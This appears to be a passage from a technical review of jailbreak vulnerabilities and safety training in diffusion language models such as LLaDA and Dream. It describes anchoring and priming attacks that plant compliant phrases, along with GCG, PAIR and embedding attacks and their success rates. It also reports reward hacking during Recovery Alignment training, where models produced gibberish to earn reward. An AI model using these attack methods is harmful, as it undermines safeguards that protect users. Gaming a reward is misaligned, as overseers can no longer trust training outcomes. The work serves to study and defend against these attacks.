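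Li and colleagues also found that harmful tokens can appear without anyone planting them. On disguised requests, a deep layer of the network gave high probability to "sorry" at some positions and to "Here" at others during the same step. The usual rule keeps the most confident predictions, which can be the compliant words. On WildJailbreak, this rule raised the attack success rate by about 10% compared with a more random choice, though more randomness made the text less fluent.

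*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined when refusal words appear. In LLaDA Instruct and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of steps and roughly the first 2–8% of positions. The researchers then tracked the refusal words through the first 16 positions of each response to see which ones the model committed.

| | A refusal word was the top prediction at some point, % | The model committed a refusal word, % | Average persistence, steps |
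|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe responses | 100 | 98.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaDA, unsafe responses | 98 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Dream, safe responses | 100 | 100 | 18.8 |
| Dream, unsafe responses | 96 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Persistence is the largest number of consecutive steps before commitment in which the combined probability of refusal words was higher than it usually is on harmless requests. In nearly all the unsafe responses, a refusal word was the most probable choice at some position for a while, but another word became more probable before the model committed to a word there.

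The 96% and 98% figures are probably somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues built their word lists automatically and removed words that were also common in answers to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming tasks. Dream's list still contains "information" and "really", which are common in ordinary prose. Flaws in the word lists are less likely to explain the large difference in commitment.

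Wang and colleagues also measured how long a refusal word keeps its influence. At a chosen step, they committed "sorry" or "can't" wherever it was the top prediction. In the base models, this reduced harmful responses at the earliest steps and did little after about step 8. In the instruction-tuned models, the benefit was gone by steps 16 to 32. Part of the decline may come from the design, because the researchers left the response unchanged if neither word was the top prediction at that step. *DiffuGuard* avoids this problem by forcing "Sorry" and reports the same trend.

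All this leaves open whether a model can find its way back after an intervention. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, followed the balance between refusal and compliance at every step. Their measure adds up a log-ratio over the set $M_t$ of positions that are still blank:

$$\Delta E_t = \sum_{i \in M_t} \log \frac{\text{probability of refusal words at position } i}{\text{probability of compliance words at position } i}.$$

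A positive value means that the model favors refusal over compliance. If refusal words have a probability of 0.3 at some position and compliance words 0.1, that position adds about 1.1 to the total. The lists contain 36 refusal words and 32 compliance words. Bach and colleagues use terms from physics, such as an energy barrier between safe and harmful responses, to describe this sum of log-odds.

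They averaged the measure over 400 requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. It stayed positive throughout on plain requests. It partly recovered after anchoring at step 1, but not after anchoring at step 8. The average cannot show whether every response recovered partway or most recovered fully while a few did not recover at all. The second possibility would fit the 17.3% success rate at step 1 in Yamabe and Sakuma's test.

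Before the model had filled in any token, the same ratio was already five to eleven times as high for harmful requests as for harmless ones. So the models usually start out leaning toward the right response. Bach and colleagues attribute the later loss of that response to the two-way context, because a committed token can shift the balance at all the remaining blanks on both sides at once. However, the measure depends on its word lists, and the English lists did not work well on Chinese prompts.

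### Leading or middle positions

Researchers disagree about where in the response a harmful phrase does the most damage. The answer affects which states recovery training should concentrate on.

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) presents evidence that text in the middle of a response can override a refusal. The researchers gave LLaDA Instruct 100 requests from AdvBench and fixed a phrase at the first, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th position. The attack success rate rose as the phrase moved later. When the response opened with an affirmative phrase, the model often reverted to a refusal within a short reply. When the phrase was in the middle, the model sometimes began with a refusal and then dropped it to stay consistent with the fixed phrase ahead.

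But Xie and colleagues used affirmative phrases such as "Sure, here is" at the start and procedural phrases such as "The next step is" everywhere else. In Yamabe and Sakuma's probe, continuation words lowered the refusal probability more than "Sure," did at the same position, so the wording could explain some of the difference. It cannot explain a rise between the 40th and 160th positions, because the phrases there came from the same set.

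Wang and colleagues placed the same compliant opening at one of five positions in a 128-token response before denoising began. On base models, they also tested a refusal in place of the compliant opening. The table gives attack success rates in percent on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Approximate position of the phrase | None | 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
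|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct, compliant phrase | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream Instruct, compliant phrase | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| LLaDA base, refusal phrase | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal phrase | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |

In this test, the start of the response matters most in all four models. But the test has the opposite bias, because its phrase, "Sure, here are the following steps:", is a natural way to begin an answer and would be odd three-quarters of the way through. Placing it that late also leaves little room for any steps after it. Separating the effect of wording from that of position would require testing both kinds of phrase at every position, with the same requests and judge.

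On current evidence, a phrase that announces an answer is probably more harmful near the start of a response, while procedural phrases can do serious damage later. In LLaDA, the misplaced opening still raised the success rate from 1.3% to 29.7% at position 96. Training that covers only the opening or only the middle of a response would leave the other part vulnerable.

The middle of a response may be harder to reach for an attacker who can only change the prompt. Xie and colleagues used GCG to optimize prompts that would make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase. The attack succeeded 33% of the time when the phrase was to start at the first token and 2% when it was to start at the thirtieth. They attribute this to LLaDA filling in its blanks roughly from left to right. Over 32 steps, the average position of newly filled tokens rose almost in a straight line, for harmless and harmful requests alike.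 Their method, MOSA, trains refusals into the middle of the response because a developer can reach it more easily than such an attacker can. This gives less protection to open models, where attackers can change more than the prompt.

### Does denoising itself make models safer?

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic about denoising in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*. They argue that diffusion models have a "safety blessing" in that repeated denoising gradually removes unsafe content, so attacks designed for left-to-right models often fail.

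The GCG attack succeeded 16% of the time against LLaDA 1.5, a diffusion model, compared with about 50% reported for the left-to-right Llama 3 8B. In some of LLaDA's responses, words like "Sure" appeared in the early steps and gave way to a refusal later. The distance to safety, $D_t$, measures this shift as the share of several responses sampled at each step that contain no refusal phrase. It fell over the course of denoising.

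He and colleagues then assume that every step multiplies the distance by some factor $\alpha_t$ below 1, or less. If an attack leaves the process at a distance of at most $\delta$ after step $t^*$, the final distance satisfies

$$D_T \le \delta \prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T} \alpha_t.$$

With $\delta = 0.8$ and a factor of 0.9 per step, 20 remaining steps would reduce the distance to about 0.10, while five would reduce it only to 0.47. The bound follows directly from the assumption, but the assumption is a hypothesis suggested by the falling curves, not derived from how the models work.

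The anchoring results fit this account badly. After an intervention at step 8, LLaDA Instruct had 120 steps left, and 43.7% of its final responses still contained no refusal phrase. Even if the distance had been at its maximum of 1 after the intervention, the average factor per step must have been at least 0.993, which is hardly a reduction. Bach and colleagues likewise saw no recovery from step 8.

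The two sets of findings may concern different kinds of tokens. Committed tokens stay fixed, so a "Sure" that later disappears must have been part of a draft. Denoising may well correct such drafts. If so, the stepwise improvement that He and colleagues describe does occur for attacks that leave only weak traces in the early drafts, but it offers much less protection once compliant words are committed.

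There is also a simpler explanation for the low GCG result. GCG needs gradients of the probability of a whole response, and a diffusion model gives only noisy estimates of these. Using such estimates, Yamabe and Sakuma had a success rate of 12.5% against LLaDA 1.5, close to the 16% above. When they used a version of the attack adapted to diffusion models, the rate was 49.5%, about the same as the figure for Llama 3 8B. This suggests that the original attack was poorly suited to the model and that the model was not especially robust.

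Reported success rates vary widely for attacks that need only ordinary access to the model. In one such attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the request. PAIR succeeded against LLaDA Instruct 18% of the time in tests by He and colleagues, 44.3% in those by Yamabe and Sakuma, and 77.5% in those by Jeung and colleagues. The choice of judge alone can produce gaps this large. Yamabe and Sakuma's figure drops to 5.0% when Llama Guard 3 replaces GPT-4o as the judge. Comparing one paper's diffusion model with another paper's left-to-right model is therefore nearly worthless.

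In a study by He and colleagues, several attacks worked less well on diffusion models than on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also differs from those models in size and safety training. A fair test would give the same safety training to a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of similar ability, and none of these studies did that.

He and colleagues, who argue for the blessing, also report its limits. When they embedded harmful requests in larger, harmless-looking tasks, the attack succeeded 86% of the time against LLaDA Instruct, 87% against LLaDA 1.5 and 33% against Dream on JailbreakBench, the benchmark built around JBB-Behaviors. In a small manual trial, it also worked on five of ten requests to Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion. For ReNeLLM, an older attack that also embeds requests, the distance to safety stayed high from the first step to the last. In these attacks the model predicts the compliant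 words itself, and once committed they are as hard to undo as words planted by an attacker.

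## Recovery Alignment: training from half-written harmful answers

Yamabe and Sakuma developed Recovery Alignment (RA), a form of reinforcement learning, to address the priming vulnerability. The model starts each practice response from a state that already contains harmful tokens and is rewarded for finishing it safely. RECAP applies the same idea to left-to-right reasoning models, but uses planted reasoning instead of scattered tokens. With a diffusion model, the developer must also decide how much of the harmful answer to leave visible and how to estimate the probability of the model's own responses.

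### One training update

The training data are pairs of a harmful request $q$ and a harmful response $r$. RA maximizes the expected reward

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,r)}\big[\mathcal{R}(q, r_T)\big], \qquad r_{t_{\text{inter}}} \sim m_{t_{\text{inter}}}(\cdot \mid r), \qquad r_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r_{t_{\text{inter}}}).$$

Here $t_{\text{inter}}$ is the intervention step, $m$ is the masking strategy, $p_\theta$ is the rest of the denoising process and $\mathcal{R}$ is a reward model. One update goes as follows:

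1. The training program draws several pairs and looks up the current intervention step, which rises during training.
2. It blanks most of each harmful response. At step 16 of 128, for example, about 16 of the 128 tokens stay visible.
3. The model fills in the blanks over the remaining $T - t_{\text{inter}}$ steps, just as it would when answering a user.
4. The reward model reads the request and the finished response and returns a number.
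5. An algorithm called GRPO compares the rewards and adjusts the network so that the better responses become more likely.

The first three steps are the anchoring test, used here for training. The harmful response supplies only the starting state. The model is not trained to reproduce it, and nobody has to write a target safe response. The visible tokens are committed, so the model has to build its safe response around them.

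### How GRPO uses the rewards

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, because an easy starting state might usually lead to 2 and a hard one to −3. Older reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict the usual reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead has the model write a group of responses to the same request and compares each reward with the group's average. As in RECAP, the advantage $A_i$ of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if six responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 0, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8/6} \approx 1.15$.

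| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The update makes the first two responses more likely and the last three less likely, and the third has no effect. Only the differences within the group matter. Rewards of −3, −4, −5, −6, −6 and −6 would give the same advantages, so if all six responses are harmful, GRPO still reinforces the least bad one. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.01 would give the same advantages again, although differences that small may be noise in the reward model. In *d1*, the first work to apply this kind of reinforcement learning to masked diffusion models, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, because they say dividing biases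 the update.

The advantages then enter a loss, which training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\},$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(r_T^{(i)} \mid q^{(i)}, r_{t_{\text{inter}}}^{(i)})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r_T^{(i)} \mid q^{(i)}, r_{t_{\text{inter}}}^{(i)})}.$$

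The sum runs over the $B$ responses in the batch. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the response's probability under the current network with its probability under the network that generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip limits how far one batch can push the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a response with an advantage of 1.73 contributes $1.2 \times 1.73 \approx 2.08$ once its ratio reaches 1.2, and raising the ratio further does not increase that contribution. For a response with a negative advantage, there is no further benefit from lowering the ratio below 0.8. If such a response becomes more likely instead, the clip does not apply and the loss still pushes its probability down.

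The last term penalizes the KL divergence between the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before training. This helps preserve the model's general abilities and style as training increases its reward.

Yamabe and Sakuma leave two details of the algorithm unclear. Their pseudocode shows one response per pair and normalizes across the batch, but their list of settings gives a group size of six, so presumably the model writes six responses for each pair. They also do not state whether the six share one contaminated state. If a different set of harmful tokens remains in each copy, a response can score well just because its own set was easy to work around, and GRPO would still reinforce it.

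The second detail is that the pseudocode computes one ratio for the whole response. With 112 blanks, a 1% rise in the probability of every token multiplies the response's probability by about 3, far above the clipping limit of 1.2. An average rise of 0.16% per token is enough to reach that limit. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by computing and clipping a separate ratio for each token. RA also avoids it if the program makes only one adjustment per batch, because the ratio is then exactly 1, but the paper doesn't give the number of adjustments.

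### The published settings

Yamabe and Sakuma used the same settings for LLaDA Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | BeaverTails, about 30,000 request–response pairs |
| Reward model | DeBERTaV3, used as it came |
| Generation length and denoising steps | 128 each |
| Masking strategy | Random |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 |
| Group size | 6 |
| Batch size | 8 |
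| Updates | 2,500 |
| Clip range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 |
| KL weight $\beta$ | 0.01 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | AdamW, $10^{-5}$ |
| LoRA | Rank 16, $\alpha = 16$, all linear layers |
| Intervention range | Not stated |
| Adjustments per batch | Not stated |

As written, the objective covers only harmful pairs, but training also included the harmless pairs in BeaverTails to limit over-refusal. If the batch size counts pairs, the 2,500 updates used 20,000 pairs, which is less than one full pass through the dataset.

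A temperature of 0.7 keeps some randomness in the responses. GRPO needs this, because six identical responses would all have an advantage of zero.

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Because RA uses LoRA, it can change the model only within fairly tight limits.

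RA uses a general-purpose reward model. According to Yamabe and Sakuma's conference slides, it scores both the safety and the helpfulness of a response, so a curt refusal does not automatically score highest. RA is easy to set up because developers can download both the data and the reward model. However, responses written around stray harmful words are probably rare in the data used to train any reward model. The paper does not test how accurately DeBERTaV3 scores such responses, and inaccurate scores would limit how well RA works.

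### Why the model's own responses are hard to score

The loss needs the probability that the model turns a given contaminated state into a given finished response, which is hard to compute because many filling orders lead to the same text. If the model fills $n$ blanks one at a time in random order, the total is

$$p_\theta(r_T \mid q, r_t) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta\big(r_T^{\sigma_k} \mid q, r_t, r_T^{\sigma_1}, \dots, r_T^{\sigma_{k-1}}\big),$$

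where $\sigma$ runs over all the orders. With 112 blanks there are about $10^{182}$ of them, and computing the probability of just one takes 112 passes through the network.

LLaDA's developers estimate such probabilities by averaging over 128 random maskings. Zhao and colleagues consider this impractical for reinforcement learning, because the program has to keep all those passes in memory to compute the gradient. They proposed a one-step likelihood, which scores every blank at once in a single pass. RA uses the same shortcut, starting from the contaminated state:

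$$\log \pi_\theta(r_T \mid q, r_{t_{\text{inter}}}) = \sum_{i \in M} \log \pi_\theta(r_T^i \mid q, r_{t_{\text{inter}}}),$$

where $M$ is the set of positions that were blank in that state. The model still writes its response over all the remaining steps. Only the scoring takes a single pass. The sum leaves out the planted tokens, just as RECAP's update leaves out the planted reasoning.

The shortcut treats the blanks as independent. Suppose a state has two blanks, and the model completes it as "I can't" half the time and "No, sorry" the other half. In a single pass, each of these words has probability one half at its position. The one-step likelihood of "I can't" is then one quarter, although its true probability is one half. The mixture "I sorry" also gets one quarter, although the model would almost never write it. When training rewards "I can't", it raises the probability of each word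 separately and relies on the later steps to combine them sensibly.

*d1* starts from a fully blank response, so its estimate predicts each token "with zero inter-token context", as *DACA-GRPO* (2026) points out. RA's estimate uses some context from the response, but only harmful tokens. The update therefore directly trains the network's first predictions from a contaminated state, in which only harmful words are visible. Later states, in which harmful words appear alongside the beginnings of a refusal, benefit only indirectly, because the same network handles every state.

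Yang and colleagues, who built MMaDA, made a similar objection to *d1*, arguing that scoring everything in one step teaches a diffusion model to act like a single-step predictor and wastes its ability to refine a text gradually. Their own algorithm, UniGRPO, blanks out varying shares of the model's finished responses and scores the missing tokens, so the model also learns from partly finished versions of its own text. RA's schedule also varies the share of blanks, but the visible tokens always come from the harmful answer.

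Another option is to score the path the model took to generate the text, instead of the text itself. According to *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this gives an exact estimate of the gradient if the program can compute the path's probability, including the choice of which tokens to blank again. In RA, that choice is random and does not depend on the network, so it drops out of the gradient, and an exact version of RA seems possible. It would have to run the gradient through more than a hundred passes per response instead of one.

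The shortcut works to some extent on other tasks. With responses of 256 tokens, the training in *d1* raised LLaDA Instruct's accuracy from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) accepts the bias to keep the method practical, and *CanvasAnneal* (2026) still uses the one-step likelihood.

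Better likelihood estimates can help considerably. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) improved on the best earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models by 3.6% on GSM8K, 18.4% on Countdown and 27.0% on Sudoku. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) lists other refinements, including DiffuCoder, which scores each response under two complementary maskings, so that the tokens hidden in one are visible in the other, and averages the results to reduce noise. Yamabe and Sakuma tried only the one-step likelihood for RA, so their results don't show how much a better estimate would help.

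### Checking the bound

Yamabe and Sakuma support the one-step likelihood with a theorem, which they derived for an attack that optimizes the prompt. It starts from a blank response $r_0$ and assumes that the network never finds the rest of $r$ harder to predict, in total, from a partly filled state than the whole of $r$ from the blank one:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_{t+1} = r \mid q, r_t) \ge \log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r \mid q, r_0) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T-1.$$

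Their Theorem 4.1 then gives a lower bound on the true probability:

$$\log p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0) \ge \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r \mid q, r_0).$$

The inequality is false as printed. A counterexample is a response with two positions and two steps, where the model predicts each correct token with probability 1/2 regardless of which other tokens are visible. The assumption holds because a state with fewer blanks has fewer tokens left to get right. The one-step likelihood is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Dividing its logarithm by $T = 2$ is equivalent to taking the square root of the likelihood, so the theorem implies a probability of at least 1/2. The actual probability is 1/4, because the model has to get both tokens right.

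The gap grows with the length of the response. With 128 positions and 128 steps, the printed lower bound on the probability would still be 1/2, while the true value would be $2^{-128}$.

The mistake is at the start of the proof, which averages over the $T$ steps and then divides by $T$ again. The standard bound, which Zhao and colleagues also give, instead divides the loss for each masked text by its mask rate, as LLaDA's training loss does. In the two-position example, the standard bound gives exactly 1/4, while the proof's first line already implies a probability of at least 0.59.

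Without the factor $1/T$, the theorem becomes

$$\log p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0) \ge \log \pi_\theta(\tilde r_1 = r \mid q, r_0),$$

which is true under a stricter assumption: seeing more of the response must never lower the probability of any of its remaining tokens. Along every filling order, each token is then at least as probable when the model fills it in as it was at the first step. The product for each order is therefore at least the one-step likelihood, and so is the average over all orders. The argument requires a random masking strategy, which RA has, and it works equally well from a contaminated state.

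The original assumption is too weak even for this corrected version because it concerns only the total. Suppose each of the two tokens has probability 1/2 when both are blank, but 1/4 once the other is visible. The assumption holds, since one remaining token at 1/4 is no harder to predict than two at 1/2. But if the model fills one blank per step, the true probability is $1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$, which is below the one-step likelihood of $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$.

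Real models probably satisfy the stricter condition most of the time but not always. Yamabe and Sakuma found that visible tokens in harmful responses made the rest more probable on average, but there may be exceptions. For example, a word that rarely occurs twice in a sentence should become less likely in one place once it appears in another.

This correction does not change how RA trains. Multiplying a quantity by a positive constant does not change where its maximum lies, and RA's loss uses the one-step likelihood without the factor anyway. The correction matters only to someone who reads the bound as an actual probability.

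A more practical weakness is that training can reduce the lower bound on a bad response's probability without reducing the probability itself. The bound is more useful for good responses, because raising it guarantees a higher minimum probability. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues make this point about the standard bound, and it also applies to the one-step likelihood.

For example, suppose a harmful completion has two words. Each has a probability of 1/4 while both are blank, and each becomes certain once the other is in place. The one-step likelihood is 1/16, but the true probability is 1/4. If training cuts the second word's initial probability to 1/100, the one-step likelihood falls by a factor of 25, to 1/400. The true probability falls only to 0.13, because half of the time the model starts with the first word, and the second is then certain.

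This is the priming vulnerability on a small scale, and it affects the responses that are most important for RA to suppress. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues address it by lowering an upper bound for bad responses while raising a lower bound for good ones. RA lacks this safeguard, although its contaminated starts may partly make up for this. In this example, a practice run that began with the first word visible would penalize the second word directly.

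### How much of the harmful answer to show

A later intervention step gives the model harder practice. Starting with very hard states is a poor idea, because GRPO can only reinforce recoveries that the model sometimes manages by chance. RA therefore raises the intervention step in a straight line during training. At update $s$ of $S$, it is

$$t_{\text{inter}} = \Big\lfloor t_{\min} + \frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max} - t_{\min}) \Big\rfloor,$$

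where the brackets mean rounding down.

For example, if the intervention step rises from 0 to 32 over 2,500 updates, it is $0 + 0.5 \times 32 = 16$ at the halfway point, update 1,250. The model is then given about 16 harmful tokens and has 112 steps left. Each earlier value lasts for about 78 updates, and the intervention step reaches 32 only at the last update.

Yamabe and Sakuma list RA's other settings in detail but don't give the range it used. Neither the paper nor the main text of their 2025 version states a default for $t_{\min}$ or $t_{\max}$. Since the range determines what the model practices on, this is the most important gap for anyone who wants to reproduce the results from the paper alone.

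In the illustrative range, only the first 78 updates start from a blank response, and after that every practice response starts from a contaminated state. By contrast, Qi and colleagues and RECAP both included ordinary starts throughout training, and RECAP training produced less safe models when every harmful request came with planted reasoning. RA does not seem to have had this problem, since the LLaDA models still refused plain harmful requests after training.

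Yamabe and Sakuma compared the linear schedule with two alternatives, using an anchoring test at step 16:

- The uniform schedule picks a random step from the range at every update. It made the models more robust, but consistently less so than the linear one.
- The constant schedule always uses $t_{\max}$. It failed to make the models robust enough. When $t_{\max}$ was small, the model never practiced on hard states, and when it was large, the model had trouble learning at all.

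The linear and uniform schedules use nearly the same mix of intervention steps over the whole run, so the difference in their results must come from the order. Yamabe and Sakuma take this as evidence that starting with easy states helps. Another possible explanation is that the last few hundred updates have the most influence on the finished model, and under the linear schedule these are the hardest. A hard-to-easy schedule would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

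The other comparison varied $t_{\max}$ from 2 to 96 under the linear schedule. Models trained with a larger maximum resisted stronger anchoring, up to the point where training became unstable. This suggests that training a model to recover after a few harmful tokens doesn't fully prepare it to recover after many.

The mean training reward stayed roughly flat for the two LLaDA models and rose for MMaDA, and it was lower with a larger $t_{\max}$. Yamabe and Sakuma explain that the LLaDA curves were flat because those models were already fairly safe and had little room to improve. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an intervention at step 16 made 88.7% of the original LLaDA Instruct's responses harmful. Since the practice states become harder throughout training, a flat reward may also mean that the model improved about as fast as its task became harder.

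### Meaningless answers with high rewards

When $t_{\max}$ was too large, Yamabe and Sakuma observed reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. The models produced meaningless responses. They do not report the value of $t_{\max}$ at which this began.

RA's design makes such an outcome likely once the starting states become too hard. At step 96 of 128, harmful tokens fill about three quarters of the response. With only about 32 scattered blanks left, the model may have no way to write something both coherent and safe. But GRPO ranks the six attempts against each other, so unless they all tie, some rank above others even if all are bad. If gibberish scores slightly better than a clearly harmful answer, the model learns to write gibberish. The KL penalty discourages this because the original model would rarely write such text, but at a weight of 0.01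 it may be too weak.

Reward hacking also complicates the choice of $t_{\max}$. A judge that looks for harmful content will probably rate a meaningless response as harmless, so a model that has learned to produce nonsense can have a low attack success rate. To choose a good maximum, a developer would need to check that the responses are both coherent and safe.

### A supervised version

Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that supervised training, such as a DPO-style method, should also be able to teach recovery. Each training example would pair a contaminated state with a good and a bad way to finish it. Training might be faster because the model would not have to write and score a group of responses at every update. They think this approach could match or exceed RA's robustness.

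The data would have taken too much work to produce, so they did not build this version. Qi and colleagues could attach an ordinary refusal to any harmful opening, but here the good response has to fit around the harmful tokens left unmasked. A stock refusal does not fit if "Finally," is at position 60 and "then" is at position 85. Masking the same harmful answer differently would also call for a different response. Someone would have to write a suitable response for each partly masked answer, or generate and check one.

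In RA, the model generates its own recovery attempts. These fit around the committed tokens automatically because the model can only fill the blanks, and the reward model scores the better ones higher. A developer could presumably save the best attempts and use them as supervised data for another model, but would still need to do the first RA run.

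## Other training targets: ending the response, refusing templates, refusing mid-response

Supervised recovery training needs a safe target for every partly blanked harmful answer, but a worded refusal rarely fits around the remaining words. A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense), the method of Jeung and colleagues, instead trains the model to predict the end-of-sequence token in every blank of a harmful response. That target fits any gap, so nobody has to write or check a response for each partly blanked answer.

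Two other methods still train the model to write a refusal, but in a different place. Refusal-Aware Denoising Alignment teaches the model to answer a half-filled template with a fixed refusal, and MOSA trains it to refuse in the middle of the response.

### A2D: an end-of-sequence token in every blank

A2D uses two sets of request–response pairs. The harmful set pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. The retained set contains harmless requests with harmless answers, and harmful requests with safe answers.

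Training masks random tokens in the responses of both sets, as in ordinary fine-tuning, with a small constant that keeps the mask rate $\lambda$ above zero. The sets differ only in their targets. The model is trained to predict the original tokens in retained responses and the end-of-sequence token at every masked position in harmful ones.

As a harmless stand-in, suppose that opening a certain blue box counted as harmful, and that the answer to "How do I open the blue box?" was "Turn the key then lift the lid". With a mask rate of 0.5, the program might blank four of the seven words:

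| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | Turn | the | key | then | lift | the | lid |
| What the model sees | Turn | ___ | key | ___ | ___ | the | ___ |
| Targets if the pair is in the harmful set | | (end) | | (end) | (end) | | (end) |
| Targets if the pair is in the retained set | | the | | then | lift | | lid |

The loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with these targets:

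$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[r_\lambda^i \text{ is blank}]\,\log \pi_\theta(r_\star^i \mid q, r_\lambda)\right],$$

where the target $r_\star^i$ is the end-of-sequence token for a harmful pair and the original token $r^i$ for a retained one. (The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the factor $1/\lambda$, but the text describes the objective as otherwise standard.) If the model gives the end-of-sequence token probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.25 in the four blanks, the negative logarithms sum to 14.5 and the loss is 29.0. If training raises all four probabilities to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.84.

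As in RA, the visible harmful words are only context, and the model is never trained to produce them. Unlike RA, A2D doesn't require the model to generate anything during training. The correct prediction for every blank is set in advance, so the model also learns from states from which it would never have recovered by chance.

This matters most for heavily contaminated states, where RA's training became unstable. In A2D, the mask rate is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so about a quarter of the harmful examples leave roughly three quarters or more of the answer visible. The target is as easy to specify for these examples as for the others.

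Jeung and colleagues' algorithm works on whole responses, although they describe the targets as covering "harmful spans". In a harmful pair, every blank gets the end-of-sequence token, even one that originally held "the". The developer therefore doesn't have to mark which words are dangerous, and the model learns to stop anywhere in a harmful answer, including at words that would be harmless on their own.

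The paper's main text gives the amount of training data as 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, but its appendix lists 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful and 1,288 retained. The appendix is probably more reliable because it gives the exact breakdown. Ten passes through 3,021 examples at a batch size of 16 take about 1,900 updates. A2D trains a LoRA correction, as RA does, and uses rank 32.

Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to the released versions of LLaDA Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, which already had safety training. The experiments therefore don't show how well A2D would work on a diffusion model that rarely refuses to begin with, such as MMaDA.

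### What the end-of-sequence probability means

Jeung and colleagues interpret the trained model as a text generator combined with a classifier for harmful content. Take a context $c$, meaning the request and the visible tokens of the response, and let $h(c)$ be the chance that a training example with this context comes from the harmful set. The loss pushes the model's predictions toward the mix of targets that go with the context:

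$$\pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid c) \approx h(c) + \big(1-h(c)\big)\,p_{\text{ret}}(\text{end} \mid c),$$

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid c) \approx \big(1-h(c)\big)\,p_{\text{ret}}(v \mid c) \quad \text{for any other token } v.$$

Here $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the distribution of tokens in the retained responses. Jeung and colleagues omit the last term of the first line, which is harmless if a normal answer is unlikely to end at that position.

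For example, suppose a harmful request comes with three harmful answers for every safe one in the training data. When the whole response is blank, $h$ is 0.75. If a visible word is ten times as common in harmful answers as in safe ones, the odds rise from 3:1 to 30:1, and $h$ rises to about 0.97. A second such word raises it to about 0.997.

After A2D training, compliant words make the model more likely to stop, the reverse of the priming vulnerability, because they are evidence that the text belongs to the harmful set. The retained set keeps the model from also stopping on harmless requests, where words like "Finally," are part of a normal answer.

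The second formula also points to a weakness. If someone running the model blocks the end-of-sequence token, the software rescales the remaining probabilities, the factor $1-h(c)$ cancels out, and only the ordinary text generator remains. The formulas are only approximate, and a harmful context has few or no retained examples to determine what the generator would do. But A2D does rely on a single token for its refusals, similar to the reset token that Zhang, Chi and colleagues used in left-to-right models. RA has no such token because its refusals consist of ordinary words.

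### Other choices of token

Besides the end-of-sequence token, Jeung and colleagues tried three other targets: a reserved symbol that never occurs in training text, the common word "the", and the rarer word "claim". MMLU tests general knowledge, and MBPP consists of short programming tasks.

| Target in harmful blanks | MMLU, % correct | MBPP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | 63.2 | 38.0 |
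| Reserved symbol | 60.5 | 31.4 |
| "the" | 55.7 | 31.0 |
| "claim" | 55.3 | 37.8 |

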